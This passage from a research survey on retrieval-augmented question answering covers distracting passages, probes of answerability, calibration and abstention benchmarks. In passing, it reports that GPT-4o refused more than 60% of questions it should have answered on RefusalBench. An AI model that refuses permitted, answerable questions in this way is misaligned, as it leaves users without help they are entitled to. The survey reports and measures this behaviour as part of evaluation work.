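Related documents lowered gpt-5-mini's score by 3 to 4 points more than random ones did, a statistically significant difference when the two document counts were pooled. The other two models showed no consistent gap. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence. Distraction is still measurable in these models, but it is much smaller than in Llama 2, where a single related document caused a drop of nearly 14 points. Some of that improvement may be due to the different task, since a whole related report may be easier to ignore than a short passage chosen for its resemblance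 to the question.

### Why a better retriever can return worse distractors

Given the Lincoln query, a weak retriever might return a list of people named Abraham, which few models would mistake for an answer. A stronger retriever replaces such passages with text about Lincoln's family, his birthplace and his age when he took office. These passages rank highly because they look like answers to the question, and a model may answer from them for the same reason. A reranker then selects among the passages again, so the irrelevant ones that remain are the most convincing.

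Cuconasu and colleagues measured this in 2025 with the same distracting-effect score, on questions from Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. The retrieval systems that found more relevant passages also returned more distracting ones. With retrievers that compare vectors, over 60% of questions had at least one hard distracting passage in the top ten.

Training the retriever on hard negatives may not help either. In the 2024 study, Cuconasu and colleagues switched to a retriever trained this way, expecting that it might better separate documents that contain the answer from related ones that don't. The documents it returned without an answer were slightly more harmful. Llama 2 scored 40.7% with one of them next to the gold document, compared with 42.8% when the document came from the original retriever.

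Part of the pattern may come from labeling errors. Kochergin and Konovalov found that stronger retrievers return more passages with answers that the dataset doesn't record. A model that correctly answers from such a passage would appear to have been misled.

A stronger retriever is still usually worth having. When Cuconasu and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B the top five passages in random order, its accuracy rose from 51.0% with keyword search to 71.0% with the best vector retriever and a reranker. The irrelevant passages that the better system returned were more misleading, but it also found the answer more often. Accuracy could be even higher if the retriever didn't return distracting passages alongside the right one. *Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) gives examples of wrong answers when relevant passages come first in the prompt.

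Standard retrieval scores treat all irrelevant passages as equally useless, so they don't capture the harm that distracting ones do. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) proposes a score that adds credit for useful passages and subtracts it for distracting ones.

### Similar to the question without answering it

Tables are a convenient way to test how well retrievers that rank by similarity can tell whether a text contains the answer. Changing a few rows or columns can remove an answer and leave the topic and wording almost the same. In *Semantically Similar, Yet Not Answerable*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) built groups of nearly identical tables in which only one table per group contained the answer. Their benchmark has 209 questions and 637 tables.

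In one example, the question is which supplier had deliveries overdue by more than two weeks in the third quarter of 2023. The right table covers that quarter and includes a delivery that was 18 days late. A retriever scored this table 0.88 and scored a table covering other quarters 0.89. The second table includes a delay of 14 days, which resembles the "two weeks" in the question but is from the wrong period and is not more than two weeks.

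The best vector retriever ranked a table from the right group first for 67.0% of questions, but ranked the table with the answer first for only 18.2%. Most of the retrievers did no better than chance at picking the right table within the right group. The near-identical tables make this a deliberately hard test, but a similar gap appeared in a small set of real company tables that had not been edited for the purpose. One retriever found the right group for 94.8% of those questions and the right table for 14.3%.

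The wrong tables then lowered the quality of the answers. A Qwen3 model had an F1 score of 0.755 when given only the right table, 0.330 with the retriever's top five tables, and 0.014 with no tables. The reported figures imply that the right table was among those five for about two thirds of the questions. If the other tables had done no harm, the score should have been about two thirds of 0.755, or 0.50. By this rough estimate, missing tables explain the drop from 0.755 to 0.50, and interference from similar tables explains much of the further drop to 0.330.

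A reranker raised the share of questions with the right table in first place from 18.2% to 57.4%. It was the same size as the retriever and started from the same pretrained model, so the gain probably came from judging the question and table together and not from a larger model. This is compatible with the finding that the irrelevant passages left after reranking are more distracting, because Amiraz and colleagues measured only those passages, while Tian and colleagues measured how often the right table came first.

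Building the skill into the retriever was harder. Tian and colleagues trained a small retriever on groups of similar tables. It ranked the right table first for 49.3% of the benchmark's questions, but for only 6.5% with the real company tables.

### Training on distracting passages

Amiraz and colleagues also tried to make the answering model harder to distract. They fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions from Natural Questions, each with five passages, and compared three ways of choosing the passages. Two used the retriever's top five, with or without reranking. The third used the most distracting passages that any of their methods had produced, and included one relevant passage in half of the examples and none in the rest.

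The table shows accuracy on new questions, including results for the 3-billion-parameter model on WebQuestions, where the overall gain was largest:

| Model and test | Training passages | No relevant passage | Relevant passage present | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, WebQuestions | No fine-tuning | 21.4% | 54.4% | 41.9% |
| | Retrieved | 20.7% | 55.1% | 42.1% |
| | Reranked | 20.3% | 54.1% | 41.3% |
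| | Most distracting | 35.0% | 58.7% | 49.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Natural Questions | No fine-tuning | 12.8% | 56.7% | 40.3% |
| | Retrieved | 21.0% | 62.4% | 46.9% |
| | Reranked | 19.9% | 63.2% | 47.0% |
| | Most distracting | 32.0% | 59.8% | 49.4% |

The paper reports a gain of "up to 7.5%", which is the difference in percentage points between models trained on the most distracting passages and models trained on ordinary retrieved ones. Most of the gain came from questions with no relevant passage. The larger model got somewhat worse at answering Natural Questions when a relevant passage was present.

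The choice of test cases also favored the method, because a third used highly distracting passages chosen in the same way as those in the training set. The other two thirds used normal retrieved or reranked results. On these, the larger model did slightly worse on all four datasets when trained on the most distracting passages than when trained on retrieved ones. The smaller model did better on two and worse on the other two. Someone whose retriever returns ordinary results might therefore see little benefit, or a small loss.

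A more basic problem for a system that is supposed to abstain is that the fine-tuning prompt didn't offer that option. The training answer was always the dataset's correct answer, even when none of the five passages contained it. The models were learning to ignore distracting passages and answer from memory, which improves accuracy by producing answers that the passages don't support.

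## Where the invented answer comes from

When a model answers a question that its passage doesn't answer, it has to get the answer from somewhere. Take the question about Abraham Lincoln's birth date again, paired with the passage about his son Robert. An unsupported answer could arise by any of three routes:

- Copying: the model answers "August 1, 1843," a date that is in the passage but belongs to Robert.
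- Recall: the model answers "February 12, 1809," which it learned in training, and presents it as if it came from the passage.
- Fabrication: the model answers "March 3, 1811," which is neither in the passage nor something it learned.

Searching the passage for the answer's words will expose recall and fabrication but not copying.

An answer doesn't always show whether it came from the passage or from the model's memory. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines a practical test, under which a piece of information influenced an answer if the model gives the answer that the information points to and would not give it without that information. If a model says "August 1, 1843" with the passage about Robert and something else without it, the date came from the passage. The test fails when the passage and the model's memory contain the same answer, because removing the passage then doesn't change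 the answer. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) found that existing methods for tracing answers to their source performed near chance in that situation.

### Copying a name that happens to be there

In DisentQA's failures with random passages, most of the unsupported answers probably came from memory. Abdumalikov and colleagues ran a second experiment with passages on the right topic. They had ChatGPT write paragraphs that discussed the question and then moved smoothly to the answer without connecting the two. For the question about King Joffrey, such a paragraph might discuss the role and then Jack Gleeson, without saying that he played it. ChatGPT included the required name 95.9% of the time.

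They gave these paragraphs to fine-tuned T5 models and counted an answer as copied if its exact words were in the paragraph. They then replaced the correct answer with another name of the same type and repeated the test.

| Model size and name in the paragraph | Gave that name | Gave another phrase from the paragraph | Gave an answer not in the paragraph | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, correct answer | 70.7% | 2.4% | 26.5% | 0.4% |
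| 3 billion parameters, substitute | 60.2% | 3.2% | 35.8% | 0.8% |
| 770 million parameters, correct answer | 68.1% | 2.4% | 29.3% | 0.2% |
| 770 million parameters, substitute | 58.0% | 4.1% | 37.7% | 0.2% |

Abdumalikov and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias, a preference for copying answers that match what the model learned in training. Their evidence is that the larger model gave the correct answer more than 28 times as often as any other phrase from the paragraph, and copied a substitute name about 10 percentage points less often than the original.

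A simpler explanation fits the numbers at least as well. The paragraphs were built to end on a name of the right type, and the model may have been responding to the name's type and position. About 85% of the copying remained after the substitution (60.2 out of 70.7), so most of it can't depend on the model recognizing the right answer. The model copied even the substitute about 19 times as often as any other phrase, but interpreting that comparison also requires a count of how many other phrases were eligible. If a paragraph about King Joffrey names only one actor, a model that answers with an actor's name has no other name to copy.

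The 10-point drop might not reflect a preference for familiar names either. When the correct answer is in the paragraph, a model that ignores the paragraph and answers "Jack Gleeson" from memory is counted as having copied. After the substitution, the same recalled answer is counted as "not in the paragraph," and the share of answers in that category rose by about 9 points for the larger model. The T5 models in DisentQA that answered these test questions from memory were right 10% to 28% of the time, depending on their size, and recall at that rate could account for the whole drop. Abdumalikov and colleagues read some of the "not in the paragraph" answers and found no clear pattern, but they don't report how many were the true answers, which would show whether recall explains the drop.

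Some of the copying may also have been reasonable. A person who reads about the actor who played Joffrey and then about Jack Gleeson in the same paragraph would probably infer that Gleeson played Joffrey. ChatGPT had instructions not to answer the question directly, but a smooth transition can still imply the answer.

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) tested the role of memory in *MemoReason*. They copied the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, replacing the real people, places, numbers and dates with fictitious ones. Each text came with 12 questions, some of which it didn't answer. If models answered the unanswerable questions mainly from memory, they should abstain more often on the fictitious copies, where they have nothing to remember.

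On unanswerable questions that called for reasoning, correct abstention rose by 4.2 points for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, fell by 5.5 for the related OLMo-3-7B-Think, and barely changed for GPT-OSS-20B. All nine models did worse on answerable reasoning questions whose answers changed with the invented facts. Familiarity clearly affects how well models read, but direct recall explains few of those errors, because the wrong answers were rarely the real-world ones.

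### Reading answerability from inside the model

A model may answer because it failed to detect that the answer was missing, or because it detected this and answered anyway. Researchers try to separate the two by examining activations, the numbers that a model computes at each of its layers as it processes text. The usual tool is a linear readout, which they build as follows:

1. Collect pairs of questions and passages that already have labels, half of them answerable and half not.
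2. Give each pair to the model and record the activations of one layer at the point where the answer begins. This produces a list of several thousand numbers for each pair.
3. Find a weight for each place in the list, so that multiplying the numbers by their weights and adding up the results gives a high score for unanswerable pairs and a low one for answerable pairs.
4. Choose a cut-off score, then test the readout on new pairs.

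Suppose the readout used three activations instead of thousands. If the activations were 2, −1 and 4 and their weights were 0.5, 1 and 0.25, the score would be 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. With a cut-off of 0, the readout would classify the pair as unanswerable. Since the readout only multiplies and adds, it can't itself compare a question with a passage. If it works on new pairs, the activations must already contain something that tracks answerability.

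Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, applied this method to three models that often failed to abstain. They trained each readout on 800 pairs, using the last layer's activations at the first token of the answer. For the unanswerable pairs from Natural Questions, they matched each question with the paragraph on the same page that was closest to it in meaning, excluding the one annotators had marked.

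The table shows their F1 scores for detecting unanswerable questions with Flan-UL2, a 20-billion-parameter model. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions that were detected with the share of detections that were correct.

| | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own abstentions, plain prompt | 46.3 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Model's own abstentions, prompt that mentions abstaining | 92.3 | 83.9 | 67.3 |
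| Readout from the last layer, plain prompt | 90.4 | 87.3 | 78.3 |
| Readout from the input layer, plain prompt | 39.4 | 42.2 | 15.1 |

The readout from the input layer is a control, because that layer represents each token separately, before the model has related it to the rest of the text. The low scores of this readout suggest that the model computes the signal as it processes the text.

With the plain prompt, Flan-UL2 almost never abstained on Natural Questions, even though its activations largely separated answerable from unanswerable questions. Mentioning the option of abstaining made the model abstain far more often, but raised the score of the readout from its activations only from 87.3 to 87.9. The model already had the information, but rarely abstained until the prompt made that information relevant. Mentioning the option also lowered the models' scores on answerable questions by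 an average of 8.3 F1 points.

Slobodkin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the answers that the models discarded. A model can keep several candidate answers while generating text and output the most probable one. For unanswerable questions, the discarded candidates often included a reply that the question couldn't be answered.

### How well the signal separates the cases

The comparison of on-topic and empty negatives used AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), a ranking measure that, unlike accuracy, doesn't depend on the readout's cut-off. Suppose three answerable pairs score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for answerability, and two unanswerable pairs score 0.6 and 0.2. Of the six possible comparisons between an answerable and an unanswerable pair, the answerable pair scores higher in all but one (0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5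 and perfect ranking gives 1.

For Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD 2.0, Zhang and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.947 with on-topic negatives and 0.923 with empty ones. Moving the cut-off doesn't change how the examples are ranked, so it can't remove this difference.

They also checked whether the readout was only detecting telltale words. On the same SQuAD articles, classifiers that used word statistics from the question and passage had a balanced accuracy of 51% to 54%, barely better than guessing, while the readout reached 89%. On this dataset, Qwen's activations contain much more information about answerability than word statistics do.

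When Zhang and colleagues used the readout to veto answers, Gemma-2-9B's overall F1 on SQuAD 2.0 rose from 70.7 to 78.9. Qwen's rose from 81.5 to 82.7, too small a change to be conclusive. Vetoing answers based on the probability Gemma assigned to the abstention response worked nearly as well, with an F1 of 78.1. So in Gemma, the signal does reach the output and makes abstaining more probable, but often not enough for the model to abstain instead of answering.

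### A signal can be readable and unused

Zhang and colleagues draw no conclusion about how the models use this signal, and a readout can't show this, because activations might correlate with answerability without affecting whether the model abstains. To find out whether they affect it, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the answers.

Slobodkin and colleagues removed the answerability signal from Flan-UL2's activations, changing them only as much as needed to prevent any linear readout from recovering it. The model's F1 for abstaining on SQuAD 2.0 fell from 50.1 to 31.2, which suggests that the model had been using the signal, or something closely tied to it. But the share of answerable questions it got exactly right also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the removal affected more than abstention.

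In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva computed the difference between a model's average activations on unanswerable and answerable examples. This difference is a direction, a list of numbers that they used to score new examples and that can also be added to the activations or subtracted from them. They computed one for each layer and for several positions just before the answer, added each in turn to the activations, and kept the one that most increased the probability of "unanswerable" as the reply.

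Adding this direction at twice its standard strength made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it at the same strength reduced abstention to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. These are averages over Llama-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and four datasets, with a prompt that offered the option of abstaining.

The direction therefore controls whether the model abstains, but it may not represent a judgement about the passage. If adding it only made the model better at noticing missing answers, the model should have kept answering when the passage held the answer. Lavi and colleagues also chose the direction for its effect on the word "unanswerable," so its strong effect on abstention is partly a result of how they chose it. Still, it separated answerable from unanswerable pairs in data they hadn't used to find it.

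In other datasets too, a question's wording can reveal that it is unanswerable. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) tested five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters on SelfAware, which has no passages and whose unanswerable questions are often philosophical or subjective. Readouts of the models' activations reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, but a classifier given only the questions' words reached 0.87. On real questions with false premises from the CREPE dataset, where wording was a much weaker clue, the readouts scored 0.69 to 0.73 and the word-based classifier 0.59. A near-perfect score on one dataset can therefore overstate what a model has detected.

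A model can also write out that a problem is unanswerable and still answer it. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, could detect that problems were unsolvable but often didn't abstain.

### Reading off the source

The same kind of readout can estimate whether an answer came from the passage or from memory. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained one in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, using examples where the answer had only one possible source. They tested whether a model could produce a name without the passage. If it could, they removed the name from the passage so that the model had to recall it; otherwise, they left it in so that the model had to read it.

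The readouts distinguished answers drawn from memory from those drawn from the passage well, with an F1 of about 0.92 at the first word of the answer. Classifiers that used only the text scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so wording explains some of this performance but not most of it. When the researchers paired random passages with questions the model could already answer, the readout attributed 92% of the answers to memory. The answers it attributed to the irrelevant passage were up to about 70% more likely to be wrong.

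Brink and colleagues also tried passages that contained the answer's words in an unrelated context, much like the paragraphs that ended with Jack Gleeson. The readout's score fell to 0.72 on these passages. Some of the results counted as errors may have been correct, because the scoring treats every answer as recalled, even if the model copied the words from the passage.

A user can't inspect a model's activations but can ask it where its answer came from. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied the replies in *Context or Knowledge*. When asked for the capital of France and given a document that says it is Paris, a model answers "Paris" and names the document as its source. It gives the same answer if the document is about the capital of Canada, but names its own knowledge as the source.

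Models store activations from the text they have already processed. Afendulev and colleagues edited this store after the model had answered but before they asked it about the source. Removing the document from the store, or replacing it with a different one, never changed the reply. They then took two runs with the same question and answer but different documents, and copied the stored activations for the question and answer from one run to the other. After this, the reply always matched the run the activations came from, even though the document hadn't changed. This held for all four models tested, which had 7 to 32 billion parameters.

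So in these tests the models' replies depended on a trace left from producing the answer, not on going back to the document to see whether it supported the answer. The trace might record that the document contained an answer, that the model used the document, or both, but the experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities. The tests also covered only runs in which the original reply was the expected one (usually more than 90% of runs), and their one-sentence documents either stated an answer or were clearly irrelevant. They don't show what a model would say after copying Robert Lincoln's birth date.

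### Why the answer still sounds confident

Models seldom lower their stated confidence enough to warn the user about an unsupported answer. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that when models with 3 to 9 billion parameters are asked for their confidence as a percentage, they give a near-maximum figure more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right.

A model's stated confidence can be far from its accuracy even when it has retrieved passages. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters three retrieved passages per question and asked for an answer and a confidence figure. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. If a group of answers has a stated confidence of 90% and half of them are right,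 the gap is 0.4. Averaged over four datasets, the error was above 0.4 for every model.

Liu and colleagues also found that adding two unhelpful passages to the right one raised the two models' average confidence, even when the added passages had nothing to do with the question. The researchers suggest that extra text gives the models false certainty. When the added passages supported a wrong answer, confidence stayed about the same as with the right passage alone, but it became a much worse guide to accuracy. These tests always included the right passage, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens when the answer is missing.

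*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found a related effect in GPT-4o and Llama-3.1, which presented wrong answers with more confidence as the share of misleading passages grew. Those passages supported the wrong answers, so the confidence is easier to understand than it would be if they only discussed the topic.

A model may report high confidence in an answer partly because it has already given that answer. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two 3-billion-parameter models answer factual questions without passages and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. When an answer was wrong, the researchers replaced it in the conversation with the true one and asked for the rating again. In some cases confidence dropped sharply, so the models had been more confident in their wrong answer than in the true one. In other cases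 it rose or barely changed.

Zhao and colleagues traced the inflated ratings in the first group to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Replacing the activity of ten of them with an average value cut Llama-3.2-3B's calibration error on one dataset from 0.570 to 0.018. This drop is less impressive than it looks, because a model that is usually wrong could get a similar score by giving every answer the same low rating.

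*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* also cites research which found that models compute their confidence while writing the answer, store it, and retrieve it when asked. Afendulev and colleagues found something similar for reports about sources. If both findings hold more widely, asking a model how sure it is won't normally make it check the passage again.

A model's confidence in its answer is also a poor guide to whether the question can be answered. Wagner measured the probabilities that models assigned to the words of their own answers. These were fairly good at separating right answers from wrong ones on SelfAware, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84, but poor at separating answerable questions from unanswerable ones, at 0.54 to 0.67. For false-premise questions from CREPE, the AUROC was 0.50 to 0.58, close to guessing, because the models assigned about the same probabilities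 to their answers to those questions as to any others.

Asking about the premise directly helped only a little. Qwen2.5-7B gave an average soundness score of 0.93 to questions with sound premises and 0.84 to those with false premises.

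## How often current systems answer without evidence

Researchers have to know which questions the supplied text can answer before they can count how often a model answers without evidence. Checking whether the retriever returned the gold passage gives unreliable labels, especially when the retriever is good. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model judge whether the text was enough to answer the question, then compared how other models responded when it was and when it wasn't.

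### What counts as sufficient

Their definition applies to a question Q and a context C, which is all the text the model receives with the question. Q and C have sufficient context if and only if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C. "Plausible" means that A′ could be an answer to the question, so a question about someone's birthplace needs a location as its answer.

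The definition doesn't mention the correct answer, so a judge can apply it in a live system, where nobody has that answer. An entailment check needs a recorded answer, and it can fail if that answer is about a different person with the same name.

A text can therefore be sufficient and wrong, like the passage that put Lincoln's birth in 1819.

Joren and colleagues count a context as sufficient if a reader can answer by combining facts from the text, without assuming missing ones. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient for the question of which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It would be sufficient if the text added that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille. Most people would answer "France" without hearing about the train, so some answers that models give with "insufficient" context are reasonable.

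The judge was Gemini 1.5 Pro with written instructions and one worked example. To test it, the researchers labeled 115 pairs of questions and contexts by hand, without looking at the recorded answers. They made the pairs difficult by including text that was closely related to the question but didn't answer it. The judge matched the human label on 107 pairs (93.0%). An entailment model scored 82.6% and a search for the answer's exact words scored 80.9%, even though both were given the recorded answer. With only 115 pairs, the judge's true accuracy could easily be a few points higher or lower.

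### Responses with and without sufficient context

The researchers gave the same hand-labeled pairs to five models and sorted the responses into correct answers, abstentions and wrong answers. Of the pairs, 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
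| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

The study's standard prompt told models to answer "using only the provided search results" and warned that some results might be irrelevant. It didn't mention abstaining, and it required every response to end with a line beginning "The answer is:". Even so, the models abstained on at least half of the pairs with insufficient context. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the most sensitive to missing evidence, giving wrong answers to 2 of the 63 questions with sufficient context and 19 of the 52 without it.

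The researchers also ran a larger test on 452 questions from FreshQA, whose answers change over time, and 500 each from MuSiQue and HotpotQA. Here, Gemini 1.5 Pro decided which contexts were sufficient. The models often answered correctly when it had judged the context insufficient:

| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 41.2% | 49.5% | 49.4% |
| GPT-4o | 44.1% | 61.4% | 59.5% |
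| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.3% | 40.4% | 38.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 6.9% | 10.1% | 37.9% |

Joren and colleagues summarize the strongest models' results as 35% to 62% correct, close to the first three rows. They attribute most of these correct answers to parametric knowledge. In other cases, the model guessed right on a yes-or-no question, or the judge had mislabeled the context. Sometimes the context contained only part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. For example, one question was which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The context named actresses but not their roles in the sitcom, so the role had to come from the model's parametric knowledge.

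Giving the models retrieved text also made them abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without it and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this drop is expected, since the text often contained the answer. But the researchers suspect that having any text makes a model more confident, which fits the later finding that even irrelevant passages raised models' stated confidence.

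All five models date from 2024 and have been replaced by newer ones, so these percentages are out of date. The definition is still in use. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD*, for example, uses it to reject questions that are meant to need several documents but can be answered from just one of them.

### Broader tests from 2025

AbstentionBench tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that they should not have answered directly. Kirichenko and colleagues measured recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstained. Average recall across all the datasets ranged from 43% to 71%. Qwen2.5 32B did best, followed by GPT-4o at 69%. These averages are weak evidence about retrieval, because many of the questions come with no passage and are unanswerable for other reasons, such as asking for an opinion or concerning an event too recent for the model to know about.

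For questions from SQuAD 2.0, the prompt told models to use only the information in the context but did not invite them to abstain. In one example, the passage describes events the University of Chicago holds in January, May and the summer, and the question asks what it holds every February. Qwen2.5 32B correctly replied that the passage didn't mention any events in February.

Larger models did no better on average than smaller ones, and training models to reason at length made them worse. Recall fell from 71% in Qwen2.5 32B to 43% in s1.1, a version of it trained for reasoning. When s1.1 was asked "How many bolts in total does it take?", with the rest of the problem deleted, it treated the question as being about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000.

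The scoring was somewhat lenient. A small Llama model judged whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Its prompt also included whether the tested model was supposed to abstain, which could have made the judge more likely to count doubtful responses as abstentions.

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *RefusalBench*, looked more closely at flawed evidence. They started with 100 questions from Natural Questions that all the leading models in the study could answer from the original passage. Language models then altered the question or the passage to introduce one of six problems:

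- an ambiguity
- a contradiction
- a missing fact
- a false premise
- a lack of detail, such as a question about a city's average income with a passage that gives only two people's salaries
- a request for an opinion or prediction that the facts can't settle

Each problem had three levels of severity. The mildest left the question answerable, so a model that refused every question would not score well. A case entered the benchmark only if every checking model approved it. A human expert then accepted 93.1% of a sample of these cases.

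Models had to either answer or return a code naming the specific problem, and a refusal with the wrong code counted as a failure. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, gave the right code in 73.0% of the cases that called for a refusal. In a harder version with several documents per question, DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, at 47.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 36.1%.

These scores make the models look more likely to invent answers than they were, because a refusal for the wrong reason counts as an error. A model that refuses because of a "contradiction" when a fact is missing hasn't given the user an unsupported answer. The difference is clearest for GPT-4o, which failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused on the single-passage version, but chose the right category only 54.1% of the time. It also refused more than 60% of the questions it should have answered, which largely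 explains its low rate of unsupported answers.

### Tests that ask models to abstain

Two tests from 2026 more closely resemble a plain retrieval failure, in which the documents are related to the question but don't contain the answer.

For *LIT-RAGBench*, Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about invented companies, products and people, so models could not answer from memory. They created 54 unanswerable cases by removing the documents that contained the answer and leaving related ones, such as those that shared keywords with the question. Another six cases had contradictory or incomplete evidence. They instructed models to answer from the documents and to say so if they couldn't.

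In English, the 15 models abstained correctly on 81.7% to 96.7% of the 60 cases. Claude Sonnet 4 did best, and GPT-5 scored 93.3%. In Japanese, the original language of the questions, the range was 60.0% to 95.0%. Llama 3.3 70B scored 91.7% in English and 76.7% in Japanese on the same cases, so a rate measured in English may not hold for users of other languages. Each case accounts for 1.7 points, so small differences between models mean little.

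The test also gives some reason to doubt that reasoning always hurts abstention. The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons at length abstained correctly on one more case in English and two more in Japanese than the version that doesn't. The difference is too small to show an advantage, but there is no sign of the large drop that Kirichenko and colleagues found in s1.1.

*Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* reports the lowest failure rates. Its questions require facts from more than one document and were generated by language models from the Wikipedia text used in HotpotQA and MuSiQue. To simulate a failed search, the researchers collected documents similar to the ones needed, had a model label their relevance, and gave the answering model five labeled irrelevant. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Gemma 4 31B identified the documents as insufficient for more than 99% of the questions, and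 GPT-5-nano did so for about 94%.

With 959 questions, those rates mean about four failures for Gemini, five for Gemma and 55 for GPT-5-nano. In these cases the models answered from prior knowledge, which the researchers counted as a failure even if the answer was true. The paper doesn't include the instruction given to the answering models, so it isn't clear how strongly they were encouraged to abstain.

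### When the text answers part of the question

Retrieved text often answers only part of a user's question. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested this with 30 cases on subjects such as British immigration and university admissions. Each question had three parts, and the reference material covered one, two or all of them. Where possible, the covered parts made it tempting to draw a particular conclusion about an uncovered part. In one case, the user asks whether they must pay a health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free, and whether their family is covered. The material states that the surcharge is compulsory and that family members have the same entitlement as the visa holder, but it doesn't state what that entitlement includes.

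Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B each answered every question five times. The basic prompt said only that the model was an advisory assistant and that reference material followed. A second version added a one-sentence instruction to answer only from the material and to say so when the material did not cover part of the question.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5, basic | Claude Haiku 4.5, with added sentence | Llama 3.1 8B, basic | Llama 3.1 8B, with added sentence |
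|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts with an unsupported claim added | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |

The basic prompt included no instruction to stay within the material, so the high rates under it don't show that the models were unable to abstain. An assistant that adds information from outside the material may be doing what the user wants, but the test counted any added claim as unsupported, even if it was true.

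With the extra sentence, the remaining errors were mostly overstatements. One model answered that the required English test score is 6.5, when according to the material only most programs require that score. Another answer was simply "No," when according to the material many job sites prohibit bots. Such errors would be hard for a reader to catch because the answer closely resembles its source.

Claude Haiku 4.5 produced the figures above as the judge, so it was grading its own answers as well as Llama's. Mohammadi also had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judge the same responses. By its judgments, the models still rarely answered uncovered parts when given the added sentence, with rates of 2% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9% for Llama. For covered parts, however, the rate of added claims was 17% for Claude Haiku 4.5, up from 2% under the first judge, and 19% for Llama, up from 8%. The finding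 that the instruction nearly eliminates answers to uncovered parts is therefore fairly secure for these two models, but the rate of overstatement depends heavily on the judge. The study is also small, and one person wrote all the cases.

### Why the rates differ so much

Llama 3.1 8B took part in three of these tests. Its results show how little a single abstention rate says about a model:

| Test | Text supplied | Instruction | Abstained |
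|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench, average | Varies, often none | Varies | 66% |
| LIT-RAGBench, English | Mostly related documents without the answer | Use the documents and say if you can't answer | 83% |
| LIT-RAGBench, Japanese | The same, in Japanese | The same | 60% |
| Mohammadi, basic prompt | Material on other parts of the question | None about staying within the material | 10% |
| Mohammadi, added sentence | The same | Use only the material and say what it doesn't cover | 94% |

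The wording of the instruction has the clearest effect, because the last two rows differ only in that wording. Slobodkin and colleagues likewise found in 2023 that Flan-UL2 abstained far more often when the prompt mentioned that option. Telling a model to use only the supplied text may not be enough. Joren and colleagues did that without offering a way to abstain, and the five models still answered 27% to 50% of the hand-labeled questions that had insufficient context. Those models were older, though, so the prompt may not fully explain the result.

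How closely the text relates to the question also matters. Comparing these studies can't isolate this effect, because their models and instructions also differ. The best recent evidence is the Australian legal test, in which the same models abstained less often with passages on related points of law than with random ones. TRIAD's documents were chosen for their similarity to the right ones, but its questions may have made them easy to reject. For example, one question is which constellation contains both a white dwarf with traces of metal from outside the star and a particular giant star about 331 light years away. A document that meets neither condition gives a model little to copy. Mohammadi's test, by contrast, used material written to suggest an answer to the missing part.

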